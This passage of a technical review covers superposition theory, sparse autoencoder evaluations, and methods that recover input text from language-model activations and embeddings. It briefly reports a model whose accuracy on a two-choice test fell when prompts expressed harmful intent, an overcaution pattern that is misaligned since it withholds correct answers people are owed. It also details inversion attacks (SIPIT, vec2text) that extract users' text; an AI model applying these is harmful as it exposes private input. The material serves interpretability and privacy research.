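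Adding a bias and a ReLU to the decoder does not lower this requirement for features that are 0 or 1, as long as k is below √n. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the linear reading does too. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU decoder had a high average score but failed every time both features were active.

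Sparse optimisation does better. Candès and colleagues (2006) studied a decoder that picks, from all feature values f with Wf = h, those with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a width of order k log(n/k) and suitable directions, it exactly recovers every input with at most k active features. Candès (2008) showed that the directions are suitable if W changes the squared length of every vector with up to 2k nonzero entries by a factor between 0.59 and 1.41. The difference between two inputs with k active features has at most 2k nonzero entries, so W cannot map two different inputs of this kind to the same h. Random directions usually satisfy the condition. The directions at 120 degrees fail it for k = 2, because W maps (1, 1, 1) to zero.

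For a million features with ten active, the formulas give these values, with natural logarithms and all constant factors omitted:

| Decoder, for every input with k active features | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One linear decoder, sufficient | k² ln n | 1,382 |
| One linear decoder, necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) | 500 |
| Sparse optimisation, sufficient | k ln(n/k) | 115 |

These values omit constants that can be large and, for the linear decoder, depend on ε, so they aren't actual widths and are more useful for comparing growth. Doubling k to 20 quadruples the top row's value but doesn't quite double the bottom row's.

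The quadratic cost also depends on demanding success for every combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the active features, draws the directions at random, and only requires that the linear decoder rarely fail. The interference terms then have random signs and largely cancel, so their total grows with √k instead of k. Without noise, a sufficient width is

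d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. For a million features, ten of them active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% risk of failure, this gives about 1,530 dimensions. Putting the same numbers into Garg and colleagues' proof, constants included, gives about 25,800. The 4,096 entries of a Llama-3.1-8B activation lie between the two. The question of whether a linear decoder can cope may therefore depend on whether it has to handle every combination or just typical ones. Vompa's simulations support the estimate for random directions, but Vompa calls the link to language models speculative.

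### When training makes features share dimensions

The theorems describe what a well-chosen W can achieve, but training may produce a different W. Elhage and colleagues tested this with small networks that compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes h = Wf and returns ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned bias. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers assign to each feature.

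In one experiment, they compressed 20 features into five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A comparison network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when the features were usually active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, often as pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, like f₁ − f₂ above. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

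Elhage and colleagues also compressed five features into two dimensions, which makes the directions easy to draw. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a regular pentagon.

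Arranging features in a pentagon causes positive interference, which opposite pairs avoid. If one feature is active at 1, the outputs for its two neighbours are 0.31, and a ReLU doesn't remove positive values. A bias of −0.31 would remove this interference, but it would also reduce the correct output from 1 to 0.69. The network has to balance the two errors, and sparsity determines how much each one matters.

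Shi and colleagues report that Scherlis and colleagues (2022) derived a more precise condition for a simpler network with a quadratic output. In that network, sharing a dimension is optimal only for features with a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability, kurtosis equals 1/p, where p is the probability of being active, so the feature would have to be active less than a third of the time. This threshold applies only to that network.

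Most of these experiments used independent features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines correlated ones and finds that they can form clusters and rings, in which features that often occur together have similar directions and their interference is helpful. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", each of which makes the other more likely and can strengthen its reading. The same overlap causes errors for an unusual combination such as Christmas in July. The unusual case matters more for recovering sources, because the usual one is easy to guess.

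### Finding directions that nobody knows

All the decoders so far use directions that are either known or chosen together with the decoder. In a trained network, researchers have to infer the directions from activations, and a perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that they found the right ones.

Suppose that exactly two of the three features at 120 degrees are active in every input, both at value 1. The only possible activations are then −w₁, −w₂ and −w₃. A method that fits the data with as few active features as possible will find these three directions, with one active at a time. They reproduce every activation exactly, but each represents the absence of a true feature. This ambiguity also affects sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions from activations.

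Klindt and colleagues give conditions under which the true features can be identified from a network's activations. The activation is a linear function of the features if it determines them, the training task depends on all of them, and training reaches the best possible solution. If the features are also sparse enough, sparse coding can recover them, though in an unknown order. These conditions are demanding, and nobody can verify them directly without knowing the true features, so Klindt and colleagues propose measuring how interpretable the recovered features are instead.

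Even when a feature is correctly identified, the network may write it along one direction while a decoder reads it along another. If the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), the two writing directions overlap considerably. But the inner product of h with (1, −1) gives the exact value of "cat", and the inner product with (0, 1) gives that of "happy". Garg and colleagues prove that in larger spaces a feature's writing and reading directions can be almost perpendicular, although this requires long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to one and the permitted error is small, the two directions nearly coincide.

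### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to combine the features it stores. Storing which of q yes-or-no features are active takes only about log q dimensions if the number of active features is fixed, but Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that computing new features can take far more. In one of their tasks, the network must produce q outputs in a prescribed order, and each output is active if two particular inputs are both active. A single architecture must work for every order, with different weights for each, and its outputs must be correct on a fixed share, greater than half, of the relevant inputs.

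Specifying one of the q! possible orders takes roughly q log q bits, which the weights must hold. A layer of width d has about d² weights, so if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, the width must be at least of order √(q log q). For a million outputs, that is about 4,500 dimensions, compared with 20 for storage, omitting constants and using base-two logarithms. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit for inputs with at most two active features. A network that computes only one particular function may need fewer dimensions.

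Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that suitable one-layer networks with random weights let a linear decoder read whether any two inputs are both active, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d. A probe that finds such a combination of inputs in a trained network could therefore be picking up something that no later layer uses.

Training also does not always find the efficient constructions. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 hidden neurons trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that this network outperformed one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an accidental mixture of the features in the target outputs. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture. Ferreira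 da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the task without the mixture and found that the network handled only half the features. It spread its neurons across all 100 only when they replaced the squared error with a measure that penalises large errors more heavily.

### From toy models to trained networks

The trained toy models prove that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but they don't show how common it is in language models. Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their networks were also trained on unlimited fresh data. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) points out that this leaves out overfitting, where a network memorises a limited training set.

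A language model is also trained for a different task, predicting text, which does not directly require it to preserve every feature of the input. The toy network is trained only to reproduce the features it receives. A language model's features may also not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite studies of trained language models in which some concepts occupy several dimensions and some quantities lie along curves.

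Neurons that respond to several features are weak evidence of superposition in real networks. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that such neurons can result from random starting weights even when the network has room to give every feature its own direction. Liu and colleagues (2025) offer more specific support. Their toy model with strong superposition predicts that loss is proportional to 1/d, and they measured a scaling of about 1/d^0.91 in open language models. The exponents are close, but other mechanisms could produce a similar one.

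A more basic obstacle to applying the width theorems is that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once. The condition for sparse recovery also depends on the matrix W, so checking it would require knowing the directions that researchers are trying to find.

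## Sparse autoencoders tested against known and unknown concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train, without labels, on the activations of a larger one. SAEs are widely used to estimate feature directions that nobody knows in advance.

### From activations to labelled latents

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from near the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each activation has 2,304 entries, and each SAE learns a dictionary of 73,728 directions, 32 times as many.

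To process an activation h, the SAE's encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix U and adds a learned bias b, which gives one score per direction. A sparsity rule σ, such as a ReLU, then sets most of the scores to zero. The resulting values z belong to the SAE's latents, its candidate features. The SAE rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction in the dictionary D by the value of its latent, adding up the results and adding a constant vector c:

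z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts U, b, D and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

The penalty also shrinks the latents' values. Suppose a single feature is active at 1 and the SAE has found its direction exactly. The loss is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the latent's value is 0.9. Several later designs control sparsity without this penalty. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest scores for each activation, and BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activation from the first part of the dictionary alone, which encourages them to put general concepts there.

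Training does not assign meanings to latents, so researchers label them afterwards. They collect the texts that activate a latent most strongly and have a language model describe what these texts have in common. To test the label, a second language model uses it to predict which other texts activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so guessing would score 0.5.

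An SAE solves the recovery problem only approximately. Its encoder uses one matrix multiplication and a sparsity rule instead of the search used in sparse optimisation. The directions are also unknown, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that finding the best set of directions, or dictionary, is computationally intractable in general and that the data may not determine a unique dictionary.

### Tests with planted features

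To find out how often the directions are right, researchers generate artificial activations from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated about 20 of them at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it (an angle of at most 37 degrees).

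When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to identify nearly every direction, so the other designs failed for a different reason. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the looser sparsity rules in those designs allow more alternative solutions.

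This is described as the simplest setting, but it is crowded. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the formula for the number of dimensions sparse optimisation needs, k ln(n/k), gives 102 without its constant, and the space has only 100. A sparse autoencoder's failure here therefore doesn't imply that it would fail in a less crowded space.

In a second test, some features were thousands of times more frequent than others, as in real data. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Much of this mismatch arises because the most frequent 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the rare concepts, which is a serious flaw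 if the goal is to find a rare one.

Real features are also related to each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged two thirds of them in trees, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. They gave the SAEs 4,096 latents because they assumed that a language model has more features than any SAE has latents. They compared each latent's activity with that of the closest planted feature using the F1 score, which is low if the latent often misses the feature or often fires without it.

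The best sparse autoencoder (SAE) design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The two averages don't cover exactly the same features, but the gap suggests that SAEs miss information that linear probes can recover from the same activations.

An SAE can reconstruct its inputs better while learning worse features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance in this benchmark but matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance and matched the features even less well, which suggests that they exploit accidental overlaps between feature directions.

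Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a best case because its features are linear directions by construction. But they acknowledge that nobody knows realistic values for the number of features or the strength of their correlations, so the benchmark may be harder than a language model in some respects.

Networks that play board games offer a more realistic test, since a network trained to predict legal chess moves has to represent much of the board. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) rebuilt chess positions from SAE latents with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. SAEs trained on a network with random weights scored 0.01, so the higher SAE score reflects something the chess network had learned. But the SAEs scored only 0.48 on a test of whether individual latents identified each property of the board, while the probes again scored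 0.98.

### What reconstructions leave out

For language models, no list of true features exists, and the most direct measure is the share of the variance an SAE fails to explain. Shi and colleagues cite a curve that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to SAEs of different sizes for Gemma 2 9B, where n is the number of latents:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The percentage never falls below 18.6%, but that limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested and may not hold for other methods.

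The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter more than its size suggests. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B that explained 86.4% of the variance. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions changed its next-token probabilities about three times as much as random errors did. This result comes from one SAE trained by a single independent researcher, although Claflin cites an earlier test by Gurnee that found factors between 2 and 4.5. The errors are also partly predictable. Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict the error from the original activation, and Shi and colleagues report R² values between 0.15 and 0.72 for different SAEs.

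### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often splits one latent into several more specific ones. This may reveal finer concepts in the network, but splitting can also lower the loss when no finer concepts exist. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which the data has exactly two true features, but a dictionary with 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, for a wide range of sparsity penalties.

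Absorption is a different failure, in which a general latent falls silent whenever a more specific one is active. Suppose a network represents "animal" along w₁ and "dog" along w₂, and the two directions are perpendicular and have length one. A text about a cat produces h = w₁, and a text about a dog produces h = w₁ + w₂. An SAE can represent both texts in either of these ways:

| Text | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
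|---|---|---|
| Cat | animal = 1, dog = 0 | animal = 1, dog = 0 |
| Dog | animal = 1, dog = 1 | animal = 0, dog = 1 |

In the absorbed version, the dictionary direction of the "dog" latent is w₁ + w₂, and the encoder's score for "animal" is the inner product of h with w₁ − w₂. Both versions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but absorption reduces the total activity for a dog from 2 to 1, or to 1.41 if all dictionary directions must have length one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours absorption, even though the two features don't overlap. Every text that activates the "animal" latent is about animals, so its label looks correct, but anyone who uses it to detect animals will miss every dog.

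Shi and colleagues take this argument from Chanin and colleagues (2025), who also found a case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words starting with S worked well overall, with an F1 of 0.81, but did not activate on the word "short". A second latent, specific to "short", carried the missing information. Switching it off lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the wrong letters, while every other latent changed this difference by less than 0.5. This test covers only one latent in one SAE. In another experiment, Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption of first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, but explained variance fell by two percentage points.

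### Differences between training runs

If the data determined a unique set of features, SAEs trained from different random starting weights should learn the same set. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents each from different random seeds. For 94% of the latents in the first SAE, the second had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so matching latents could still point about 45 degrees apart.

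Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) studied which latents reappear across runs. Stable latents contributed most to reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But the unstable latents of different runs lay in similar low-dimensional subspaces, so the runs seem to have captured much the same information and divided it differently among their latents. The label of an unstable latent may therefore apply to only one run.

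Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions using about four of its latents per direction, which suggests that many latents are combinations of simpler parts. It is unknown whether the network uses those parts.

### A control with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when training can barely change its dictionary directions. In their main control, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They also trained some SAEs with a frozen dictionary and others with frozen encoder weights.

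They compared these with normal SAEs on several standard measures. For probing, they selected the one or five latents that best indicated a concept and trained a classifier on them. For causal editing, they transferred latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score combines the success of the edit with the preservation of other facts. These are the results for BatchTopK in Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents:

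| Measure | Fully trained | Nearly random dictionary | Frozen dictionary | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The nearly random dictionary also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

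The scores support this conclusion for interpretability and causal editing, but the probing scores are further apart than they look, because guessing already gives an accuracy of about 0.5. Above that baseline, the nearly random dictionary gains only 72% as much accuracy as the trained SAE with one latent and 64% as much with five. The gaps, 0.062 with one latent and 0.126 with five, are also too large to be benchmark noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated one SAE from the same layer of Gemma five times and estimated that two single scores must differ by 0.035 with one latent and 0.012 with five to be distinguished from noise.

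The constraint is also looser than "nearly random" suggests. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach about 0.6 with a real feature. This freedom can't fully explain the results, though. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which limits the learned part to about 0.31, the score for probing with one latent fell only to 0.637 and the score for causal editing to 0.681.

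A better explanation is that the encoder was still trained. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. An encoder could learn to detect French text even if the corresponding dictionary direction were random. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder weights instead, only about 30% of the latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. High scores are therefore weak evidence that the dictionary directions are right, but the control doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing.

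The causal editing result also depends on the layer and the task. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only slightly above 0.5, so the test could barely separate them from the controls. Shi and colleagues point to a GPT-2 test by Makelov and colleagues that measures how well editing a few latents reproduces a specific change in behaviour. On that test, SAEs with frozen dictionaries did markedly worse than trained ones.

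Some other benchmarks are themselves misleading. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and recommends dropping two of its measures. Both switch off latents to isolate a concept, and at some settings their scores get worse during training. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from planted features, with the correct directions and exact values. On one of the two measures, it ranked below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs. Automated interpretability and causal editing need real language, so nobody could check them against planted features.

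### Where latents have been useful

SAEs can still be useful when their dictionaries are imperfect. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise professions from the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the training texts, gender predicted the profession perfectly, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers identified 67 latents that influenced the classifier's output. A person then read the texts that activated each latent and switched off the 55 latents that seemed irrelevant to the profession.

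On balanced test texts, switching off selected latents in Pythia raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off 55 random latents left it at 24.4%, so the gain depended on which latents were switched off. A method that classified texts by their similarity to 20 hand-picked keywords reached 67.7%. In Gemma-2-2B, the same edit raised accuracy only from 18.2% to 50.0%, while the keyword method reached 86.7%. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised this accuracy to 89.0% for Pythia and 92.9% for Gemma.

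The random control is convincing evidence that people could use the latents to find an unwanted cue without labelled examples of it. They had to know gender was the unwanted cue, though, and the researchers didn't compare the edit with a direction trained to detect gender. The edit also changed the output of an added classifier, so it doesn't show whether Pythia itself uses those latents to predict text.

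A 2025 Anthropic report comes closer to showing that. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompts also expressed a harmful intention. Suppressing a single latent associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The report didn't test broadly for side effects.

When the concept is known in advance, supervised methods usually do better than SAEs. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared detection methods on 500 concepts, and several methods trained on small labelled datasets beat SAE latents. In their steering test, which scores outputs from 0 to 2, SAE latents averaged 0.165 and prompting averaged 0.894. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) greatly improved the SAE steering results by using labels to select latents, but prompting still scored higher. The main advantage of SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to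 look for, which these comparisons don't measure.

### From a latent to a source

A latent's direction helps to rebuild activations, but the network may not use it. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents near one direction with very large variance. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had only two latents near that direction.

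Even a latent that the network uses doesn't identify the part of the input it came from. An SAE receives one activation at a time, without the text. If a latent for "French" is active at the last token, attention may have brought that information from a single quoted word or from a whole paragraph, and the latent's value could be the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to trace the computation from the input to the activation, for example with attribution graphs built on learned features.

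## Experiments that reconstruct text from hidden states and embeddings

Reconstruction experiments try to recover the words of a text from activations. Knowing that a latent for "French" is active isn't enough to do this. The experiments' success depends most on whether the decoder receives an activation for every token, which makes the task fairly easy, or a single vector for the whole text, which makes it hard.

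### Activations at every position

Nikolaou and colleagues based their inversion algorithm, SIPIT, on their injectivity theorem. SIPIT requires the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. Since each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt is "a b". SIPIT runs the model on each token and compares the results with the observed activation at the first position. Only "a" matches. It then keeps "a" fixed, runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c", and compares the results with the observed activation at the second position. Only "a b" matches, so the second token is "b".

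SIPIT identifies each token before moving to the next, so the numbers of candidates add up instead of multiplying. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about one million. Testing complete prompts against only the last activation could take 50,257²⁰ trials, or about 10⁹⁴.

SIPIT rarely needs the full million, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 10% of them random token sequences. SIPIT recovered every token, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the candidates in random order also recovered every token but averaged 3,890 seconds per prompt. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method for finding prompts that approximate a given effect, recovered none. In a separate test with prompts of up to 200 tokens, SIPIT took only slightly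 longer at the last layer than at the first.

SIPIT also tolerates some noise. By the same reasoning as with von Strauss's margin, it still picks the right token if the error is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of the possible next tokens. As evidence, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 50 prompts of ten tokens each from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 270 candidates for Llama. But if the search used the same quantised model that had produced the activations, rounding affected both sets of activations equally and there was no noise to tolerate. A harder test would compute the activations at one precision and search at another, since such a mismatch moved TinyLlama's final activations by 0.93 on average.

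SIPIT's perfect score is weaker evidence about compression than it seems. The search already has the earlier tokens, so each activation only has to distinguish one token from 50,256 others, which takes at most 15.6 bits. A network that passed each token along without mixing it with the others would score equally well. The experiment confirms that an activation identifies its own token once the prefix is known, but it doesn't test whether the last activation alone is enough to recover the other 19 tokens.

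One clear strength of SIPIT is that it accepts a token only if that token reproduces the observed activation. Its reconstructions don't depend on knowing which text is likely, which is why it also works on random tokens.

### A slower search and its errors

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a related search on GPT-2 Small, again with activations at every position. For each unknown token, they start with an arbitrary vector and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's last-layer activation is close to the observed one. They then list the tokens whose learned vectors are nearest to the adjusted vector, run the model on each in turn, and accept the first that reproduces the activation. If none does, they accept the nearest token and continue.

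On ten-token prompts from web pages, this method recovered 66.9% exactly when the search took up to 1,000 steps per token and considered the 2,000 nearest candidates. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the longer candidate list, but the number of steps also doubled. In another of their experiments, 2,000 steps with the shorter list recovered about 84%. By that figure, the extra steps account for more than half of the improvement, although the two experiments used different samples of prompts. A list of 10,000 candidates is also a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the search is closer to trying every token.

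The most frequent errors involved "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the learned vectors of common function words lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to a neighbouring word. They conclude that names, technical terms and numbers, which are often the sensitive part of a text, are the easiest to recover. This is plausible, but their evidence is a count of errors, and "the" is so common that it would rank near the top even if every token failed equally often. Failure rates for individual tokens would be more convincing.

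An attacker can tell without the original text whether this search succeeded and, if not, where it first went wrong. After choosing each token, the researchers run the model on the recovered text and measure how far its activation is from the observed one. For correctly recovered prompts, the squared error stays around 10⁻¹¹. In failed recoveries, it jumps at the first wrong token and keeps rising. By the end of the prompt, the total errors for correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

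Słowikowski and Majewski present this as an advantage over SIPIT, but SIPIT has the same check, because it stops at a token only when the activations match. SIPIT is also faster and more accurate. On the same 100 prompts, the released SIPIT code recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower search recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. The slower search takes longer mainly because it tests real tokens only after the gradient search has ended, whereas SIPIT tests one after every step.

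### One embedding for a whole text

Many search systems store each document as a single vector, an embedding. Developers train embedding models to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so that a system can find relevant documents by comparing vectors. Recovering a text from its embedding is harder than the task SIPIT solves, because there is no separate vector for the first word, so the decoder has to guess the whole text at once and then improve the guess.

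Morris and colleagues introduced the best-known method, vec2text, in 2023. It uses two language models. The first turns the target embedding into an initial guess at the text. The method then computes the embedding of this guess. The second model receives both embeddings, the difference between them, and the guess, and writes a corrected text. Repeating the embedding and correction steps brings the embedding of the guess closer to the target. The strongest version keeps several candidate texts at each step and continues with the best of them. An attacker who uses vec2text doesn't need the embedding model's weights, only the ability to obtain embeddings for texts they choose.

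Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the original experiments. The following table gives the share of 32-token texts that vec2text recovered exactly from GTR-base, an open embedding model:

| Stage | 2023 result | 2025 reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0% | 0% |
| 1 correction | 0% | 1% |
| 20 corrections | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| 50 corrections | 40.6% | 59.1% |
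| 50 corrections, several candidates | 92.0% | 94.0% |

The initial guess is never exactly right, although its overlap with the original (token-level F1) is already 67%. The method recovers the exact text by repeatedly comparing the guess with the embedding. Seputis and colleagues used the decoder that Morris and colleagues had released, so they confirmed the measurement but didn't show that training a new decoder would work as well.

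Exact recovery falls sharply for longer texts. For texts of about 81 tokens and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 embedding model, the original study reported 8.0% exact matches and the reproduction 8.1%. The recovered texts were still close to the originals, and their embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the targets. The average was the same for the 32-token texts, 94% of which were recovered exactly. At this level, similarity barely indicates whether a recovered text is correct, whereas a wrong token causes a clear jump in GPT-2's activations.

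Results for the same OpenAI model also show how much recovery depends on the decoder. Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts exactly, using a decoder they had trained on texts of that length. They never released that decoder, so Seputis and colleagues used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens and recovered only 4.8%. Both decoders read the same kind of embedding for texts of the same length from the same collection, so the difference comes from the decoders. The lower figure would have been a poor estimate of how much the embeddings contain.

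### Why the recovery rates are not comparable

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained new vec2text decoders for GTR-base and for two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested each on 800 texts from each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. These are the shares they recovered exactly:

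| Texts | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The figure for GTR-base was 92% in the 2023 study and at most 14.8% here, so the settings of the experiments must explain a large part of the gap between that 92% and the 47.4% reported here. The gap therefore doesn't show that newer embeddings reveal less.

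Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept one candidate text, whereas the 92% result required 50 corrections and several candidates. Keeping only one candidate lowered the 2023 figure to 40.6%. Morris and colleagues also gave their decoder an easier test by training and testing it on texts from the same collection and of the same length. Elaasar and Lopes trained their decoders on web passages of up to 128 tokens and tested them on short instructions, encyclopaedia text and code. The results for ada-002 show that such a change of length can badly affect a decoder. However, Elaasar and Lopes use a slightly more lenient definition of an exact match, which ignores capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

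Comparing categories within their study is fairer, but the differences still have several possible explanations. Many health questions begin with phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder can learn to predict. Code contains punctuation that must be exactly right, and the decoder may have been trained on little code. Every embedding model did worse on the paraphrased instructions, which are intended to mean the same as the general ones but are worded differently, possibly because the wording was less familiar to the decoder or because embeddings separate paraphrases poorly.

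With 800 texts per category, the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points for a rate near 25%. The gap between health and general instructions is far too large to be sampling noise, but the gap between 9.9% and 9.0% could easily be. Each decoder was trained only once, and retraining could also change the results.

### Longer texts and fluent decoders

A newer approach replaces vec2text's small language models with a large one that takes the embedding directly as input. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write the abstract of a clinical trial from a single embedding of that abstract. A small network converts the embedding into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size of Llama's token vectors, which becomes part of the prompt. The abstracts average 304 tokens, far longer than the texts on which vec2text works well.

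Ondov and colleagues, who did not aim for exact recovery, measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated and original abstracts. ctELM scored 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the best vec2text variants, even though those variants received a separate embedding for each section of the abstract. However, the comparison favours ctELM in one respect, because its input embeddings came from the same model used for scoring, while those for vec2text came from GTR-base.

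The score is also hard to interpret on its own. Two abstracts that differ only in a drug's dose or a trial's result may have almost the same embedding, even though the difference could be crucial to a doctor. Even the original vec2text decoder, which was not designed for texts of this length, scored 0.70. Comparing abstracts of unrelated trials would show how much of the similarity arises only because both texts describe clinical trials.

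ctELM also wrote plausible abstracts from embeddings that no text had produced, such as points between two real ones. A fluent and detailed abstract is therefore no evidence that the trial it describes exists. The embedding does influence what the model writes, though. When the researchers moved embeddings in directions associated with the age or sex of the participants, the generated abstracts changed accordingly.

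### Consequences for privacy

Anyone who stores activations or embeddings should protect them like the text itself. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a system that stores hidden states is effectively storing the user's words, so the same data-protection duties should apply. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion from Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a language model's weights are not personal data. That opinion concerned training text, whereas activations come from the text a user has just entered.

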